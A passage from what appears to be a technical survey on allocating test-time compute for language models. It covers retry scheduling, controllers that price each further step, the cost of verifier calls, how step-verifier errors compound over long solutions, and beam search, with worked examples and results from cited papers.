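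Multiplying the average number of attempts per task by the average pass rate gives a builder a rough warning that the 95% rule may gain little. The rule captured at least half of the possible gain when this product was 4 or more, and at most 13% when it was 1.5 or less. No workload had a product between 1.5 and 4.

### Taking turns when success can be checked

A verifier lets the system drop solved tasks and decide after each attempt which task to try next. If the pass rates are known, the system should start with the task that has the highest rate and work down. If no information distinguishes the tasks beforehand, it should always try the unsolved task with the fewest failures, because each failure is evidence that a task is hard. This amounts to round-robin, where every unsolved task gets one attempt before any gets another.

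*More Bang for the Buck* (2026) describes a similar queue. The system tries the task at the front up to a set number of times, removes the task from the queue if solved, and otherwise moves it to the back. With a limit of one attempt, this is round-robin.

Most of the benefit comes from not spending more attempts on solved tasks. In simulations on CodeContests, *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* reports that stopping at the first accepted program saved 5% to 25% of the budget with almost no loss in success. Using the saved budget on unsolved tasks raised the share solved by 0.56 percentage points on average. The gain was small partly because the generators never solved most of the tasks, so extra attempts could do little.

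A system needs information about the individual tasks to beat round-robin. Bae used a related model's past results on the same problems to set a starting range of plausible pass rates for each problem. A standard method called Thompson sampling then draws a pass rate at random from each unsolved problem's range and selects the problem with the highest draw for the next attempt. Each failure shifts that problem's range downwards.

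On 128 MATH problems with 16 attempts per problem, Pythia-1.4B solved 14% with round-robin allocation and 27% when Pythia-6.9B's results guided the allocation. Two other policies gained about as much from the same information. Without Pythia-6.9B's results, none of the three policies beat round-robin by more than 0.3 percentage points.

The gain depends on how well the past results rank the problems. When Bae added noise to those results, the gain for Pythia-1.4B fell from 12.2 points at a rank correlation of 0.93 to 4.2 points at 0.67 and 0.6 points at 0.42. At 0.29, the guided system did slightly worse than round-robin.

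Sources of information that required less compute mostly fell near or below that break-even point. Strong language models rated each problem's difficulty from its text, but the ratings had a correlation of only 0.36 to 0.40 with the Pythia models' pass rates and added at most 1.7 points to the share of problems solved. Estimating difficulty from 16 new attempts by a smaller model lowered that share by 1.7 to 4.2 points when Bae counted those attempts against the budget.

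Guidance can also lower accuracy on easy workloads. Bae generated new attempts at 200 of the harder MATH500 problems with Qwen2.5 models. Round-robin with the 1.5-billion-parameter model already solved 91% at 16 attempts per problem. Guidance from the 7-billion-parameter model lowered this by 4.2 points because it directed attempts away from the few hard problems that remained. Blending the guided starting ranges with a common one removed the loss. On the weakest Qwen2.5 model, at four attempts per problem, guidance alone gained 2.9 points and a blend chosen on calibration data gained 1.6.

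### How verifier errors change the allocation

Those results assume a perfect verifier. Bae repeated the test with invented errors and measured the gain over round-robin in points:

| Problems and generator | No errors | 1% false acceptance | 2% | 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH, Pythia-1.4B | 11.1 | 10.1 | 6.7 | 0.6 |
| MATH, Pythia-6.9B | 11.7 | 8.8 | 7.3 | 0.3 |
| MATH, Gemma-2B | 3.4 | 3.4 | 1.9 | 0.0 |
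| CodeContests, Llama-3-8B | 3.3 | 2.7 | 1.9 | 0.3 |

At a 5% false acceptance rate, an impossible task leaves the pool with a wrong answer after 20 attempts on average. For Pythia-1.4B, 64% of the problems had no correct stored attempt. Removing all of them from the pool takes about 0.64 × 20 = 12.8 of the 16 attempts available per problem. Nearly every task therefore leaves the pool within the budget whatever order the system tries them in, so choosing the order well gains almost nothing. The false acceptances do more harm by leaving so many tasks with wrong answers.

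A false rejection rate of 20% barely changed the gain, since a rejected task stays in the pool. If the rates of false rejection and false acceptance are the same for every task, the best order doesn't change, so the system should still prioritize the task with the highest pass rate.

Learned verifiers did badly on hard problems in Bae's test, which used stored reward-model scores for questions that Llama-3.1-8B answers correctly less than 30% of the time. With thresholds that accepted 1% of wrong answers, the reward models accepted only 2% to 15% of correct ones. The best of them, a process reward model from the Qwen family, accepted 54% of correct answers on MATH500 when the threshold let through 5% of wrong ones. On GPQA, two attempts per question solved 23% with a perfect verifier and at most about 1% with a learned one, so when verifiers are this weak, improving them would help far more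 than dividing the budget better.

The evidence for guided allocation comes mainly from replayed attempts by open models with at most 70 billion parameters, and the gains are largest for the weakest models. Guided allocation also requires past results on the same tasks, which are available to a team that runs the same tests on every new release but not to a service that answers new questions. Bae treated attempts as independent, so the results don't cover retries with feedback. For new tasks with a reliable check, round-robin is the sensible default.

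### Pricing each further step

A service that handles tasks as they arrive can't compare them all at once, but it can set a fixed minimum value for an attempt and make only the attempts worth more than that. In the three-task example, any minimum between 0.072 and 0.090 leads to the same split of two, four and no attempts.

Liang and Kawaguchi (2026), in *Confidence-Calibrated Inference Expansion for Evaluator-Guided Test-Time Reasoning*, built a controller that applies such a price after every step. It can return the current answer, return a more cautious fallback, or pay for another step and decide again. For each option, a small statistical model predicts the chance of ending with a correct answer, and the controller picks the option with the highest

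predicted success − price × compute − uncertainty penalty.

Suppose the controller predicts 70% accuracy for the current answer, 74% for the fallback and 75% after further work, and the next step uses a fifth of the maximum budget. If the controller deducts 2 points of accuracy for using the maximum budget, it deducts 0.4 points for this step. That is less than the 1-point gain over the fallback, so the step is worth taking, ignoring the uncertainty penalty. If it deducts 10 points for the maximum budget, it deducts 2 points for the step and returns the fallback. It deducts nothing for any steps after the next one, which makes continuing look slightly better than it is.

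Liang and Kawaguchi tested the controller in two settings, with three open models of 4 to 14 billion parameters. In the first, the system starts with four solutions to a mathematics problem and can expand to 8, 16, 24, 32 and finally 48. The current answer is the one the verifier scores highest, and the fallback is the most common answer. In the second, the system writes a draft and can revise it up to four times using a judge's criticism, with the first draft as the fallback. They counted the tokens used by the verifier and the judge as well as the generator:

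| Setting | Policy | Accuracy | Share of maximum compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| More solutions | Most common of 32 | 72.3% | 78% |
| More solutions | Most common of 48 | 73.5% | 100% |
| More solutions | Controller | 72.6% | 55% |
| Revision | Best fixed number of rounds | 68.1% | 63% |
| Revision | All four rounds | 68.8% | 100% |
| Revision | Controller | 68.4% | 53% |

The controller used 30% less compute than the best fixed policies in the first setting and 16% less in the second, with almost the same accuracy. It used more compute on hard problems, sampling more solutions straight away for 18% of the easiest MATH problems and 57% of the hardest.

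The accuracy figures are less certain than the savings. In the first setting, half of the average comes from only six problems from the 2025 AIME competition, each run 16 times per model. The compute figures exclude the full runs needed to train the controller. Liang and Kawaguchi estimate that a system would have to handle between 3,000 and 20,000 queries to save as much compute as those runs used, and changing the model, verifier or prompt would require training again.

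### A longer first attempt instead of a check

The fixed policies in that comparison vary the number of solutions or revisions, but not the length of the first attempt. Dip, Zhou and Zhang (2026) varied that length in *Think Again or Think Longer?*. They gave Qwen3-4B up to 4,096 tokens for a first attempt. A controller then either accepted the answer or asked the same model to run at least two checks and repair the answer if any failed. For comparison, they gave the model up to 8,192 tokens for a single attempt.

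| Policy | MATH500 accuracy | Average tokens | GSM8K accuracy | Average tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short first attempt | 59.0% | 4,313 | 93.4% | 1,180 |
| Check every answer | 75.5% | 8,125 | 93.4% | 2,932 |
| Check selected answers | 76.3% | 7,104 | 94.5% | 1,335 |
| Long first attempt | 76.0% | 5,124 | 94.5% | 1,157 |

Checking only selected answers worked better than checking them all. On MATH500, it cut the share of problems where a correct answer became wrong from 2.2% to 1.0%, although the difference in overall accuracy could be due to chance. But the longer first attempt matched selective checking on both sets and used 28% fewer tokens on MATH500.

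This happened because many short attempts never finished. On MATH500, 45% of them reached the token limit, so a second call often completed a solution that the limit had cut off. On GSM8K, checking raised accuracy from 15.8% to 52.6% on the 38 attempts that had run out of tokens, but lowered it from 95.7% to 94.6% on the 1,281 that had finished. This also explains why a controller using simple signals, such as whether the attempt reached its limit, came within 0.4 points of one using a trained language model.

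On GSM8K, the higher limit even reduced average token use, because fewer attempts needed an extra call to extract an answer. A token limit is only a maximum, so actual token use is a better basis for comparing systems.

On CommonsenseQA, a set of everyday reasoning questions, checking every answer instead lowered the model's accuracy from 76.5% to 72.3%. Taking the most common of five answers raised it to 78.4% but used five times as many tokens. The experiments cover one small model, and a model that rarely runs out of tokens would gain less from a higher token limit. Still, raising the limit is easy to test before building a controller.

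### Continuing or restarting a long attempt

An unfinished attempt may already contain the right idea, and restarting would throw it away. It may also be stuck on a wrong idea, in which case more tokens are wasted. Hasan, Jain and Samin (2026), in *When Does Longer Reasoning Help?*, treat a proof as two stages: finding a workable strategy, then carrying it out. They divide compute into blocks of 200,000 output tokens. If p(j) is the chance of first finding a strategy in block j, and ε(m) is the chance of finishing the proof within m blocks of finding it, the chance of success within K blocks is

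s(K) = p(1)ε(K) + p(2)ε(K − 1) + … + p(K)ε(1).

After k blocks, continuing for another h blocks adds s(k + h) − s(k) to the overall chance of success. Restarting adds (1 − s(k)) × s(h). The system should choose whichever is larger.

Suppose the generator has a 10% chance of finding a strategy in each block until it finds one. It then has a 50% chance of finishing the proof within the same block and a 90% chance of finishing by the end of the next. Then s(1) = 5% and s(2) = 13.5%. Continuing after a failed first block adds 8.5 percentage points to the overall chance of success, and restarting adds 4.75. If every strategy led to a finished proof within the same block, each choice would add 9 points. If half of the strategies led to a proof within the same block and the rest never did, continuing would add 4.5 points and restarting 4.75.

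Hasan and colleagues measured the two stages separately on 57 olympiad problems. For each problem, they ran 24 fresh one-block attempts to estimate the ordinary success rate. They also ran three longer attempts that started with a correct strategy, stated in at most 25 words, to measure how quickly the generator could carry it out. With the strategy supplied, GPT-5.5 finished 162 of 171 attempts in the first block and 168 within eight blocks. Claude Opus 4.8 finished 113 in the first block and 153 within eight, so continuing past the first block helped it much more.

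They then used these measurements to choose between continuing and restarting after each of the first seven blocks. Compared with always making the better choice on each problem, the method lost an average of 1.50 successes per decision point, out of 171 attempts per model. Always restarting lost 2.13, and always continuing lost 4.30. Picking the better of the two fixed rules for each model in hindsight lost 1.79. The method lost less than this hindsight choice for three models but more for Muse Spark 1.2 (1.57 versus 0.57).

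The improvement is small, and measuring it required a correct strategy for every problem, which a system facing a new problem won't have. The results also count a success if any proof along the way was correct, so they assume that a verifier would recognise it. The most practical part of the method is measuring how often a model finishes once it has the right idea. A builder could measure this on old problems, then favour long attempts for a model like Opus 4.8 and treat attempt length as unimportant for one like GPT-5.5.

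### Charging verifier calls to the budget

Counting only attempts leaves out the compute used by the verifier. In the earlier threshold example, requiring three passes at the loose threshold took 4.2 attempts and 7.5 verifier calls per task, while the middle threshold took 4.7 of each. If a verifier call uses a tenth as much compute as an attempt, the totals are equivalent to 4.95 and 5.17 attempts, so requiring three passes uses slightly less compute. If a call uses as much compute as an attempt, the totals are 11.7 and 9.4, and the middle threshold uses less.

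Singhi, Bansal and colleagues (2025), in *When To Solve, When To Verify*, show how much this can change a conclusion. They compared majority voting, which returns the most common answer, with a verifier that writes out its reasoning before scoring a solution. For S solutions with M checks each, the total cost is

S(1 + vM),

where v is the cost of one check relative to one solution. Their trained verifier could write twice as many tokens as the generator, so v = 2. With 32 checks, each solution costs as much as 65 solutions without checks.

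On 128 MATH problems with Llama-3.1-8B, the verifier matched majority voting with a quarter as many solutions but eight times as much total compute, once its checks were counted. It needed 128 times as much compute to beat majority voting's best result by 3.8%. With QwQ-32B, a model trained for long reasoning, it needed four times as much compute to match majority voting on the 2025 AIME and 16 times as much for a 2.5% improvement. Checking helped most on hard problems, where the correct answer is less likely to be the most common one.

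Majority voting needs short answers that a program can compare, so it can't replace a verifier for essays or most code. For those tasks, the compute used by each check matters more than whether to check at all. Singhi and colleagues found that a trained verifier reached the same accuracy as an untrained one with up to 16 times less compute. *Budget-aware Test-time Scaling via Discriminative Verification* (2025) recommends verifiers that give a score without writing out reasoning. These process each solution only once, which leaves more of the budget for new attempts.

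Singhi and colleagues found that the best number of solutions grows as the 0.57th power of the compute budget, and the best number of checks per solution as the 0.39th power. If the budget grows tenfold, the number of solutions should therefore rise about 3.7-fold and the number of checks per solution about 2.5-fold.

This ratio doesn't hold everywhere. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* compared one call to a language-model judge with a majority vote of nine on the same solutions, where each call used as much compute as an attempt. On MATH500, using nine calls instead of one changed accuracy by at most 0.3 points, because the judges share so many errors there. On GPQA, it raised accuracy by 1.2 points with 4 solutions, 3.3 with 16 and 4.8 with 64.

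Compared with the best split in hindsight between generating answers and judging them, always using one judge call lost 0.1 points on MATH500 and 2.6 on GPQA for a fixed budget. Always using nine calls lost 1.7 points on MATH500 and 3.8 on GPQA. A rule adapted from Singhi and colleagues was nearly optimal on MATH500 but lost 1.2 points on GPQA. Choosing the split from a labelled sample of tasks lost less than 0.1 points on both benchmarks, so running such a pilot is safer than borrowing a ratio from another system.

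When a check is expensive, a cheap score can decide which attempts deserve one. Dughmi, Haghifam and Kalayci (2026), in *Adaptive Generate-Rank-Verify*, derive the best rule for a system that must keep going until an exact verifier accepts an output. Let g be the cost of generating and scoring an attempt, c the cost of a check, and h an attempt's chance of passing, given its score. The system should check an attempt only if h is above a break-even level t, which satisfies

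c × average of max(h − t, 0) = g × t.

The expected total compute is then c/t. Suppose an attempt takes 1 unit of compute and a check takes 10. A fifth of the attempts score well and pass half the time, and the rest pass 5% of the time. The equation becomes 10 × 0.2 × (0.5 − t) = t, so t is one third. The system should therefore check only the attempts that score well, which takes an expected 30 units. Checking every attempt would take 79. If a check took only 0.1 units, t would fall to about 0.013, and checking every attempt would be best.

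In practice, these chances are unknown in advance, so Dughmi and colleagues' method works in rounds, generating more attempts and checking more of the highest-scoring ones each time. They compared it with policies that generate a fixed number of attempts and check a fixed number of the highest-scoring ones. Among the fixed policies that solved every problem, the one that used the least compute still needed 2.9 times as much as their method on competition mathematics and 5.5 times as much on competitive programming. These tests included only problems with at least one correct stored attempt. On an impossible task the method would never stop, so it still needs a retry limit.

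Choosing which intermediate steps the verifier scores can also help. *Adaptive Test-Time Compute Allocation via Learned Heuristics over Categorical Structure* (2026) reports that, on MATH500, sending every intermediate state to the verifier took 64 calls and gave 45.0% accuracy. Filtering the states first took 58 calls and gave 47.6%. Adding a learned score to help choose among them took 54 calls and gave 51.8%.

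## How an early verifier error affects later steps

When a verifier checks each step of a solution, the generator bases later steps on the ones already accepted, so a wrong score at step 2 can affect every step after it. If the verifier accepts a wrong step, later steps start from a wrong premise, while rejecting a correct step uses up retries and can lead the generator off a correct path.

### Two errors in one solution

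Take an invented problem. A shop buys 40 lamps at $15 each, sells three quarters of them at $25, and sells the rest at half that price. How much profit does it make? Suppose the generator misreads the fraction at step 2 and the verifier accepts the step:

| Step | Correct trajectory | After the false acceptance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 × $15 = $600 spent | 40 × $15 = $600 spent |
| 2 | 30 lamps sell at full price | 10 lamps sell at full price |
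| 3 | 30 × $25 = $750 | 10 × $25 = $250 |
| 4 | The other 10 sell at $12.50 | The other 30 sell at $12.50 |
| 5 | 10 × $12.50 = $125 | 30 × $12.50 = $375 |
| 6 | $750 + $125 − $600 = $275 profit | $250 + $375 − $600 = $25 profit |

Steps 3 to 6 in the right-hand column contain no new mistakes, so, as in the cookie problem, a verifier that checks each step only against the prefix will pass all four. Averaging the six scores would also hide the error.

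A verifier that also compares each step with the problem might detect at step 4 that 30 lamps are too many to sell at half price. By then a simple loop can't correct the earlier error, because it never deletes an accepted step. It rejects step 4 and samples another from the same prefix, where "the other 30" is the only consistent continuation. The retries run out, and at best the loop stops without returning a wrong answer.

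Suppose the generator writes step 2 correctly and the verifier rejects it, commenting that the step ignores the half-price lamps. If the loop resamples, the generator will probably write the same correct step again, and the verifier may well reject it again. If the loop revises, the generator may respond to the comment by swapping the two groups of lamps, which leads to the right-hand column. In this way a false rejection can cause a false acceptance, and if the verifier rejects every correct version of a step, it can accept only a wrong one.

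### Ten steps in a row

Suppose a solution has ten steps, the generator gets each one right with probability 0.9, and a single wrong step makes the solution wrong. Without checks, about 35% of solutions (0.9¹⁰) are correct.

Add a verifier with T = 0.9 and F = 0.2, no retry limit, and errors that are independent from one attempt to the next. The share of accepted steps that are right is

(0.9 × 0.9) / (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1) = 97.6%,

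and 0.976¹⁰ is 78%. If the verifier accepts half of the wrong steps instead of a fifth, 94.2% of accepted steps are right, and only 55% of trajectories are.

The loss grows with the number of steps. Over thirty steps, 48% of trajectories are right with the better verifier and 17% with the worse one, compared with 4% without checks. To get 95% of ten-step trajectories right with T = 0.9, the verifier can accept at most about 4.2% of wrong steps. The limit falls to 1.4% for thirty steps and 0.4% for a hundred. An error rate that looks good in a test of single steps can therefore be far too high for a long solution.

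False rejections add little work under these assumptions. With F = 0.2, the loop makes 12 attempts per trajectory. On average, it rejects 1.1 correct steps and 1.0 wrong ones. About half of the retries are therefore needless, but each requires generating only one more step.

The calculation counts trajectories without a wrong step, which is not the same as counting right answers. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026) found that correct answers to school mathematics problems often come with invalid written reasoning, and more often on harder problems. A step verifier also sees less of the reasoning when a model does more of it without writing it down, an ability that improves with better pretraining and some changes of architecture, as Wang, Low and colleagues (2026) found in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*

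### A retry limit and a verifier that repeats its mistakes

If the errors are independent, limiting each step to three attempts has little effect. The verifier rejects 17% of attempts, so it rejects three in a row only 0.5% of the time.

The result is very different if the verifier makes the same mistake on every retry. Suppose that at 10% of steps it rejects every correct version, and that at 20% of steps it accepts every wrong version. A test on single attempts would measure the same T = 0.9 and F = 0.2 as before. These are the outcomes for ten steps:

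| Verifier's errors | After three rejections | Every step right | Wrong trajectory returned | Nothing returned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent, no retry limit | – | 78% | 22% | 0% |
| Independent | Stop | 75% | 21% | 5% |
| Independent | Keep the third attempt | 77% | 23% | 0% |
| Repeated | Stop | 28% | 8% | 63% |
| Repeated | Keep the third attempt | 72% | 28% | 0% |

When the verifier repeats its errors, a loop that stops after three rejections completes fewer correct trajectories than a generator with no verifier. Repeated false rejections cause nearly all of this shortfall. A ten-step solution has a 65% chance of containing at least one step whose correct versions the verifier always rejects, and more retries can't get past such a step. Repeated false acceptances do no extra harm. If only false acceptances repeat and there is no retry limit, 80% of trajectories are correct, slightly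 more than with independent errors, because the verifier rejects a wrong step it can recognise on every attempt.

The table also reverses the earlier finding that returning the last rejected attempt is the worst way to answer. Here the generator is right 90% of the time at every step, so no step is impossible. If the verifier's errors repeat, the third attempt is correct at 91% of the steps where the verifier rejects all three, so keeping it recovers most of the lost trajectories. But in a real solution, one step may be much harder than the rest, and keeping a rejected attempt at that step would usually be a mistake.

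A builder can test whether the verifier's errors are independent across retries by taking correct steps that it rejected, generating several other correct versions of each, and counting how many it accepts. If it accepts these about as often as it accepts correct steps in general, the errors are close to independent. Scoring the same wording again is a weaker test because it measures only the noise in the score.

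### Small errors that grow with length

In the ten-step example, the verifier either accepts a wrong step or doesn't. Slightly inaccurate scores can also do serious damage over a long sequence. *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues, 2025) uses two small constructed examples to show how.

Both examples use an existing method that has no fixed threshold. It chooses each action, which can be a single token or a longer piece of text, with a probability proportional to the generator's probability for that action times the verifier's score for the resulting prefix. It can do this by proposing an action and accepting it with a probability that rises with the score, much like an accept-or-retry loop. When answers are either right or wrong, the ideal score is the chance that the generator would finish correctly from that prefix. With ideal scores, the method produces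 each correct answer as often as the generator would if it resampled whole answers until one was correct.

**A slight bias towards one action.** The generator chooses a, b or c with equal probability at every step, and an answer is correct if it contains no c. The verifier's scores are perfect except that they are slightly too high, say by 10%, whenever the latest action is a. The method should choose a and b equally often, but it chooses a with probability 1.1/2.1, or 52.4%. That is hard to notice at any one step. Over a long answer, the count of a's gives it away:

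| Steps | Average number of a's | Number without the bias | Distance between the two distributions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 52 | 50 | 19% |
| 1,000 | 524 | 500 | 55% |
| 10,000 | 5,238 | 5,000 | 98% |

The last column is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to the same event. Rohatgi and colleagues prove that this distance grows at least in proportion to ε√H until it levels off, where ε is the size of the bias and H is the number of steps.

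Every answer in this example is still correct, because the verifier never accepts a c. However, the bias destroys the mix of answers. That matters to someone who generates varied test cases for a program, but not to someone who needs one correct answer. The example assumes that the bias favours the same action at every step. A judge that slightly prefers one style of step would come close to this.

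In one example, the generator writes 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the reward is the share of 1s. The target balances earning reward against staying close to the generator's normal behaviour, and it contains 1s at 73% of steps. The verifier runs one step late, giving each prefix the correct score for the prefix one step shorter. The two options at any step share that shorter prefix, so they receive the same score. The verifier therefore gives no guidance, and the method writes 1s only half the time.

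The late score is 1.86 times too high after a 0 and about a third too low after a 1, so it is always off by less than a factor of two. The loss in average reward is the same at any length, but if a task has a pass mark, the effect on the pass rate grows with length. If an answer needs at least 60% 1s to pass, the ideal method passes 90% of the time with ten steps and the delayed method passes 38% of the time. With a hundred steps, the pass rates are 99.8% and 3%.

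This example assumes that the delay affects every step and that the method can't undo earlier actions. The score for the next prefix shows whether the last action was good, and Rohatgi and colleagues' own method uses such information to delete recent actions.

A trained verifier's score can also drop only after the verifier has accepted an error. In one test, Rohatgi and colleagues had a language model complete sequences of brackets so that every bracket closed correctly. On a sequence where the guided method succeeded about half the time, the first mistake most often came at position 4, 5, 6 or 8 of 17. The verifier's average score fell quickly after the mistake, well before the end of the sequence, but a method that only moves forward could not go back and correct it.

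The effect of score errors doesn't always grow with length. If every score is within a factor κ of the ideal one, the output distribution's distance from the ideal one is generally at most H√(2 ln κ), apart from a small sampling error. The factor H disappears if the scores are consistent, meaning that each prefix's score equals the average score of the possible next prefixes, weighted by the generator's probabilities. The bias towards a makes the scores inconsistent, because after a correct prefix the average score of the next prefixes is 5% too high, while the prefix's own score is either exact or 10% too high. Training a verifier to predict success from sampled continuations doesn't enforce consistency. A builder whose verifier estimates the chance of success can test for it by scoring a prefix, sampling many next steps from the generator, and comparing the prefix's score with the average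 score after those steps.

### What a small step verifier got wrong

Real trajectories mix several faults, unlike the constructed examples, which isolate one at a time. For *Dual-Track CoT*, Patil, Ramesh and Chatterjee (2026) read 50 real trajectories in full. They trained two copies of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, one to write the next step of a GSM8K solution and the other to score it from 0 to 3 and give a short hint. The system accepts a step that scores 2 or 3, and after a fixed number of retries it accepts the step whatever its score.

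Checking the steps did not improve on the original model, which solved 39 of the 50 problems in a single pass. The trained step writer solved 36 with the trained verifier and 34 without it. With so few problems, these differences could be due to chance. A version of the pair that relied on prompts instead of training solved only 12, partly because it rarely marked its final answer in the required form.

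On at least three problems, the verifier rejected a correct opening step. One of these, about a download that pauses partway, is a real case of the false rejection in the lamp example. The generator's first step fitted a reasonable way of dividing up the time, but the verifier called the logic wrong and gave an irrelevant hint about the "load". The generator then treated the load as an average rate and divided the file size by the elapsed time, when it should have added the time before the pause to the time after it.

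The verifier's more common error was to accept a step that had correct arithmetic but answered the wrong question. In one solution, the generator correctly calculated the profits on jewellery and gadgets, then subtracted one from the other, which the question did not ask for. In another, it invented calendar years for a problem that gave only ages, and the verifier accepted them because the sums were consistent with the invented timeline. A third solution used 0.15 for 150% instead of 1.5. The verifier accepted this too, and the mistake affected the entire solution.

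The retries let some errors through. In a problem about sticky notes, the verifier correctly flagged that the equation left out 23 of them. The generator kept returning the same equation, and after enough attempts the verifier raised its score and accepted it. A noisy judge can also eventually pass a repeated wrong answer, but here the verifier had already identified the exact error.

The verifier could also give high scores to steps that made no progress. On one problem, the generator wrote the same sentence for several steps in a row, and the verifier gave each copy a high score with positive feedback. Each copy was true and followed from the prefix, so a check for correctness alone would not reject it. Such loops were more common when the token budget was large. To prevent them, Patil and colleagues use a program that reduces each step to its numbers and arithmetic signs and rejects a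 step that matches an earlier one, without calling the verifier. With this program, the system solved one more problem at three of the token budgets they tried, which is too small a difference to show a benefit. Still, the safeguard takes little compute, and a step verifier needs some way to judge progress as well as correctness.

Patil and colleagues did not count how often each fault occurred, so the examples show only that these faults can happen. A larger verifier would probably make fewer of these mistakes. Steps that answer the wrong question are likely to remain the hardest to catch, because the verifier must compare each step with the goal of the whole problem.

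### Drift from one accepted step to the next

A step can make the next one harder even if it isn't clearly wrong. *CollabVR* (2026) provides figures from video generation, where a model solves visual puzzles and shows everyday tasks by producing short clips. A model that understands images and text plans one action, a video generator produces a clip of it, and the planning model accepts or rejects the clip. Each clip starts from the last frame of the previous one. The system allows up to three steps, with up to three attempts each, and if all three attempts are rejected, it passes on the best one.

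On 72 tasks, the share of steps that still failed after all three attempts was:

| Step | Steps attempted | Still rejected after three attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 72 | 31.9% |
| 2 | 60 | 31.7% |
| 3 | 52 | 46.2% |

*CollabVR* attributes the jump at step 3 to accumulated drift. The verifier accepts clips with small distortions, which carry over into the next clip, and eventually the starting frame is too damaged for the generator to carry out the planned action. In 36% of all steps, every attempt fails and the system builds on a failed clip anyway, which makes the drift worse.

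The explanation is plausible, but the table is weak evidence for it. The percentages correspond to 23, 19 and 24 rejected steps, and the difference between steps 2 and 3 could easily be chance. The tasks also differ, because the 20 that finished in one or two steps were probably easier. If all 23 rejections at step 1 came from the 52 tasks that went on to a third step, those tasks already had a 44% rejection rate at step 1.

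A separate comparison gives better evidence that unchecked errors carry over to later steps. Splitting tasks into steps for the generator Veo 3.1 without checking the clips lowered the average score from 0.481 to 0.446. Adding checks and retries raised it to 0.550. Splitting the task therefore helped only when the system also screened clips before using them as starting points, even though the verifier made many mistakes. On 250 clips labelled by humans, it accepted 84.8% of the good ones and 34.4% of the bad ones.

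Drift of this kind may be weaker in text, since a generator can copy "$750" exactly from one step to the next. The closest equivalents are probably a rounded number that later steps treat as exact, or a term whose meaning gradually changes. An agent that edits files is more like the video system, because each action starts from the state left by the previous one.

### Where in a trajectory verifiers detect errors

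A single error rate for all steps can hide differences between early and late steps. Chen, He and colleagues (2025), in *Better Process Supervision with Bi-directional Rewarding Signals*, compared two types of step verifier on PRMBench, a benchmark for such models. There, a process reward model learns to predict whether each step is correct, while a value model learns to predict the chance that the partial solution will reach the right answer. The process reward model was better at detecting errors in the early steps, and the value model was better in the later ones.

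After two steps of a long solution, the outcome depends mostly on steps that the generator hasn't written yet, so even a serious error may change a value model's predicted chance of success only slightly. Near the end, little remains uncertain. Many step verifiers are trained on sampled continuations, which makes them value models in this sense, whatever their developers call them. They may therefore be least reliable early in a solution, when an error can affect the most later steps.

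In the ten-step example, if a verifier accepts half of the wrong steps in the first five positions and a tenth in the last five, 70% of trajectories are correct. Swapping the two rates does not change this accuracy. But when the higher rate comes first, the generator writes an average of 1.9 steps per trajectory after an error, compared with 0.9 when it comes last, so it wastes about twice as much compute on solutions that are already wrong.

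Chen and colleagues trained one model to give both kinds of score and added them, with a weight on the predicted chance of success. The combined score detected errors better than either verifier alone at every stage they plotted. Beam search, which keeps several partial solutions and drops the lowest-scoring ones, was 3.8 points more accurate on MATH500 with the combined score than with the process reward model. Their plot leaves out step 1 and everything after step 15, so it doesn't show how well any of the verifiers judges an opening step. A builder can measure that by grouping labelled steps by position before computing T and F, although the late positions will contain few examples.

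### Why finding the error late wastes attempts

Detecting that a solution contains an error is less useful if the feedback points to the wrong step. Wolf, Wies and Shashua (2026), in *When Does In-Context Search Help?*, analyse a model that writes a complete attempt, marks one step as wrong, and tries again with all its earlier attempts in its context. Each time the model marks a step, that step becomes less likely by a fixed factor in later attempts.

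Suppose a solution has 20 steps with two options at each, and the first step of an attempt is wrong. All 2¹⁹ (524,288) complete solutions that begin with that step fail. Feedback that identifies the first step as the error makes all of them less likely. If the feedback points to the last step instead, only one of them becomes less likely, and the next attempt will probably repeat the original mistake with a different ending.

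Wolf and colleagues prove a general version of this. If the feedback points only to steps in the second half until it has ruled out all the wrong ones there, the chance of choosing the right first step stays the same for the first 2^(n/2) attempts, as it would if the attempts were independent. Here n is the number of steps, so this is about a thousand attempts for 20 steps and a million for 40.

If the feedback has a reasonable chance of naming the earliest wrong step, the number of attempts needed grows roughly in proportion to the number of steps multiplied by the number of options at each, instead of exponentially with the number of steps. This holds even if the feedback sometimes misses that step, or can only name it after the same mistake has appeared in several attempts. If the feedback is always a few steps late, the bound on the number of attempts needed grows exponentially with the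 delay, so even a short delay can add many attempts.

These results assume an idealised model that gives every correct next step some minimum probability and never resumes from a prefix that the feedback has ruled out. Wolf and colleagues found that current reasoning models return to such prefixes, and they consider this a major cause of failed attempts. In a small test of the other main assumption, they inserted one error into chains of arithmetic and equation solving and asked a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model to find it. The model often identified the exact step but occasionally chose a much later one. Planted errors in short calculations are probably easier to locate than a misreading of the problem.

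Wolf and colleagues also prove that if a model approves a wrong step and makes that step more likely, the chance of a correct solution always falls. They conclude that ruling out wrong steps is much more robust than reinforcing steps that seem right.

Wrongly approving a step and wrongly penalising one can have the same immediate effect but different later effects. If a correct and a wrong option each start at 50%, an approval that multiplies the wrong option's weight by e (about 2.7) lowers the correct option's probability to 27%, and so does a penalty that divides the correct option's weight by e. After a wrong penalty, the model chooses the wrong option more often, fails, and receives feedback against that option, which restores the balance. Wolf and colleagues show that if the feedback wrongly penalises each correct step at most d times, the number of attempts needed grows only in proportion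 to d. They have no similar guarantee for approvals. A failed attempt must contain a wrong step somewhere, but it doesn't show that any particular step was right.

An accept-or-retry loop increases this difference, because an accepted step stays in the prefix permanently, while a rejection discards only one attempt. This favours a strict threshold for individual steps. In the ten-step example, with no retry limit and independent errors, moving from T = 0.9 and F = 0.2 to T = 0.6 and F = 0.05 raises the share of correct trajectories from 78% to 91% and the number of attempts from 12 to 18. But if the stricter verifier rejects every correct version of 40% of steps, at most 0.6¹⁰, or 0.6%, of trajectories can pass every check without an error, however many retries are allowed.

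## Recovering from early errors

A loop that never deletes an accepted step can't undo a false acceptance. The usual remedy is beam search, which keeps several prefixes at once. At each step, the generator writes a few continuations of every prefix, the verifier scores them all, and the system keeps the highest-scoring ones, up to a fixed number called the beam width. One overrated prefix does little harm as long as a correct one stays in the beam.

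### How pruning removes the only correct path

In the lamp problem, the shop sells three quarters of its 40 lamps at full price. Suppose the beam width is two and the generator offers four versions of step 2 (the scores are invented):

```
$600 spent
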